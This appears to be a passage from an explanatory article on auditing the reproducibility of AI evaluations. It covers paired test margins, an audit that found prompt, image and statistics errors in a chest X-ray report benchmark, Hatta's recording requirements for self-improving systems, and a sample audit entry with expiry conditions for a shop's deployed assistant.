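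An auditor who has the result for every message often needs fewer messages, because both runs used the same ones and their results can be paired. With 500 messages, the paired interval would fall inside the margin if the runs disagreed on at most 18. This is hard to achieve when a system's answers vary from run to run.

The auditor could also run each of the 500 messages ten times. This reduces the effect of variation between runs, but the sample still has only 500 different messages. That would be enough for a claim about those particular messages, but a claim about customers' questions in general needs more messages.

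On SWE-bench Verified, single runs of the same setup can differ by several points, so a 3-point margin would be too strict without repeated runs. A margin chosen after the rerun is a very weak test, because someone who has seen an interval of −2.9 to −0.3 can decide that 3 points is acceptable.

### The audit of a radiology benchmark

Scores can also match perfectly when the experiment behind them went wrong. Kozłowski audited a benchmark of AI-written reports on chest X-rays, using project files preserved on 27 July 2026. The benchmark was meant to compare two prompts, A and B, across five model families and 30 X-ray studies, for a total of 300 reports. Kozłowski traced each stage from the plan to the public release without rerunning any models.

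| Layer | Intended | Found in the files |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | A compared with B | All 60 Claude calls used a third prompt, C |
| Images | Normal black-and-white X-rays | Four reached the models with black and white reversed |
| Selection | Frontal views from the official test set | 25 frontal views, one side view and four with no view recorded; cases from outside the test set could also enter |
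| Outputs | 300 reports | 297; one file was missing, and two were empty although the log marked them "ok" |
| Labelling | Software reads each whole report and lists its findings | It read only the first 4,000 characters of five reports, and nobody had checked its accuracy |
| Statistics | Each finding compared with the same finding for the same case | After a gap in the data, the code compared results for different cases or findings |
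| Release | Files that match the corrected paper | Old model names and results |

The prompt error occurred because one part of the program copied the default prompt before another part tried to replace it, so the replacement had no effect. File names and column headings still used the labels A and B, so the experiment would have looked balanced to anyone reading the results.

The statistical error is just as easy to miss. If one model has no result for the second item on a list and the code drops the missing entry, that model's result for the third item moves into second place. The code then compares that result, and every later one, with other models' results for the wrong items.

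Kozłowski could correct this error because the individual results were still available. Of the 420 combinations of case and finding, 369 had a result for all ten combinations of model and prompt. Matching these properly changed Cochran's Q, which measures how much the ten success rates differ, from 154.73 to 182.29. Of the 45 comparisons between pairs, the number with a p-value below 0.05 rose from 26 to 27, or from 18 to 20 after adjusting for the number of comparisons. A reviewer had suggested 28 instead of 27, but none of the methods Kozłowski tried gave that number.

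The new figures are reproducible but provide no reliable information about the models. Nobody ran the comparison between A and B for Claude, so no calculation can recover it. Kozłowski withdrew the claims about performance and prompts, and used the statistics only to describe the archived results.

Other material was never kept. The files did not include the requests as the providers received them, the labelling software's raw responses and full settings, or the exact versions of some models. Kozłowski therefore sorts the evidence into three levels of verification:

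| Level | What someone could check |
|---|---|
| Public | Totals, figures, file checksums, and the statistical code on artificial data |
| Controlled, for a reviewer with permission to use the medical data | The individual results behind the statistics, the image files' technical data and the stored labels |
| Impossible for anyone | The original requests, the raw responses and some model versions |

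A member of the public can confirm that the code works but cannot reproduce the counts of 27 and 20, which need the restricted data. Kozłowski also inferred the finding about prompt C by inspecting the code, without having the requests themselves.

Kozłowski designed the original benchmark, carried out the audit and judged the claims, and no one else has repeated the work. A single small project also cannot show how common such errors are. But the worst one is easy to catch. If the program had saved a hash of each prompt as it was sent, Kozłowski could have seen from the first pair of Claude calls that A and B were the same. An auditor of the shop's assistant should ask for the text that reached the model, since a file called "system prompt, final version" may never have been used.

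### Hatta's requirements and the reproducibility budget

Kozłowski's audit was limited by what people had happened to keep. Hatta proposes deciding in advance what a developer must record, and sets out seven requirements. They are meant for future AI systems that can improve or copy themselves, though Hatta thinks the first five can also be applied, with increasing effort, to current and near-term systems.

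| Requirement | What it asks for |
|---|---|
| R1. Complete inputs | The exact training data, code, settings, starting weights or seed, software and hardware |
| R2. Deterministic training | The same inputs give identical weights, or the developer states a reproducibility budget |
| R3. Known software and hardware | The developer names the hardware, or supplies software that removes the differences |
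| R4. Outside confirmation | Independent bodies retrain the model, or at least run it again, and publish hashes of the results |
| R5. Record of self-improvement | A signed log of every change the system makes to itself |
| R6. Recursive verifiability | Every such change leaves the system reproducible |
| R7. Affordable checks | Start with small, specialised models, and accept checks of a sample of the training |

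Hatta describes R6 as an open research problem and accepts that full reproducibility is unrealistic for the largest models at 2026 prices. Open-1B supports both points, because it meets much of R1 to R3 but does so for a small model and at several times the normal cost.

The most useful idea for other audits is the reproducibility budget in R2, which Hatta defines as "the admissible numerical tolerance and the statistical test used to certify it". The shop's 3-point margin and 90% interval are such a budget, for a test score instead of a set of weights. R1's list of inputs covers how a model was made, so an auditor of a deployed system would have to add the system prompt, filters, tools and other parts of the deployment configuration.

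### A sample audit entry

Hornung and colleagues suggest grading reproducibility on five scales: which materials are available, how thorough the check was, who did it, how much of the result can be reproduced, and how good the code is. A single grade would hide these differences. They trust a check least when the authors do it themselves, somewhat more when a colleague on the same team does it, and most when the journal does it.

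Their proposal is for journals, where papers stay the same after publication. A deployed system can change the day after an audit, so an audit entry also needs an expiry condition. The example entry below uses invented details and assumes that the shop has enlarged its test to 5,000 messages.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | The assistant, as configured on 12 May, answers 83% of the returns test correctly |
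| Materials held | All messages, reference answers and replies from both runs; the grader; harness settings; the system prompt, filters and tools in use on 12 May |
| Materials missing | The model's weights; the host's hardware, numerical precision and batch sizes |
| Level reached | Equivalent scores; the auditor also recomputed both scores exactly from the saved replies |
| Tolerance | 3 points, agreed on 10 May; the rerun scored 81.4%, with a 90% interval for the difference of −2.9 to −0.3 |
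| Who reran it | An outside auditor, paid by the shop, on 26 May; no shop staff took part |
| Expiry | Any change to the model, system prompt, filters, tools or host; otherwise 26 August |

The score fell slightly between the two runs, and without the host's records the auditor cannot rule out that the host changed something in those two weeks. The fixed date is there because the shop may never learn of a change on the host's side. The entry does not include the audit's assurance level, which would need a separate statement of what the auditor took on trust.

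Suppose the host withdraws the model on 30 June and the shop moves to its successor. The entry then expires under its own terms and no longer supports any claim about the assistant customers are using. A score of 83% from the new model would be a new result, not a reproduction of the old one.

But a customer might complain in September about advice she received in May, which would make the old claim matter again. Nobody can rerun the test, but if the log of saved replies is trustworthy, a second auditor could still recompute both scores from it and test whether a different grader would have given the same marks. METR was in a similar position with OpenAI's deactivated research model, because it could read the model's transcripts but not test its behaviour. If the shop had kept only the totals, the second auditor would be limited to inspection.

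The sample entry therefore has a flaw, since it gives one level and one expiry date for two different things. It should separate the level the auditor reached on 26 May, which remains a fact about the past, from the level that someone could reach today:

| Date | Highest level available for the May claim | Does the claim apply to the current assistant? |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Equivalent scores | Yes |
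| 1 July, with replies saved | Recomputation from saved outputs | No |
| 1 July, with only totals saved | Inspection only | No |

With an open-weight model, the shop could have kept a copy and rerun the test after the host withdrew its service. It would still need to know the host's precision and other serving settings to recreate the May system. Without them, a different score could come from the new setup, and the auditor could not tell whether the original claim had been wrong.
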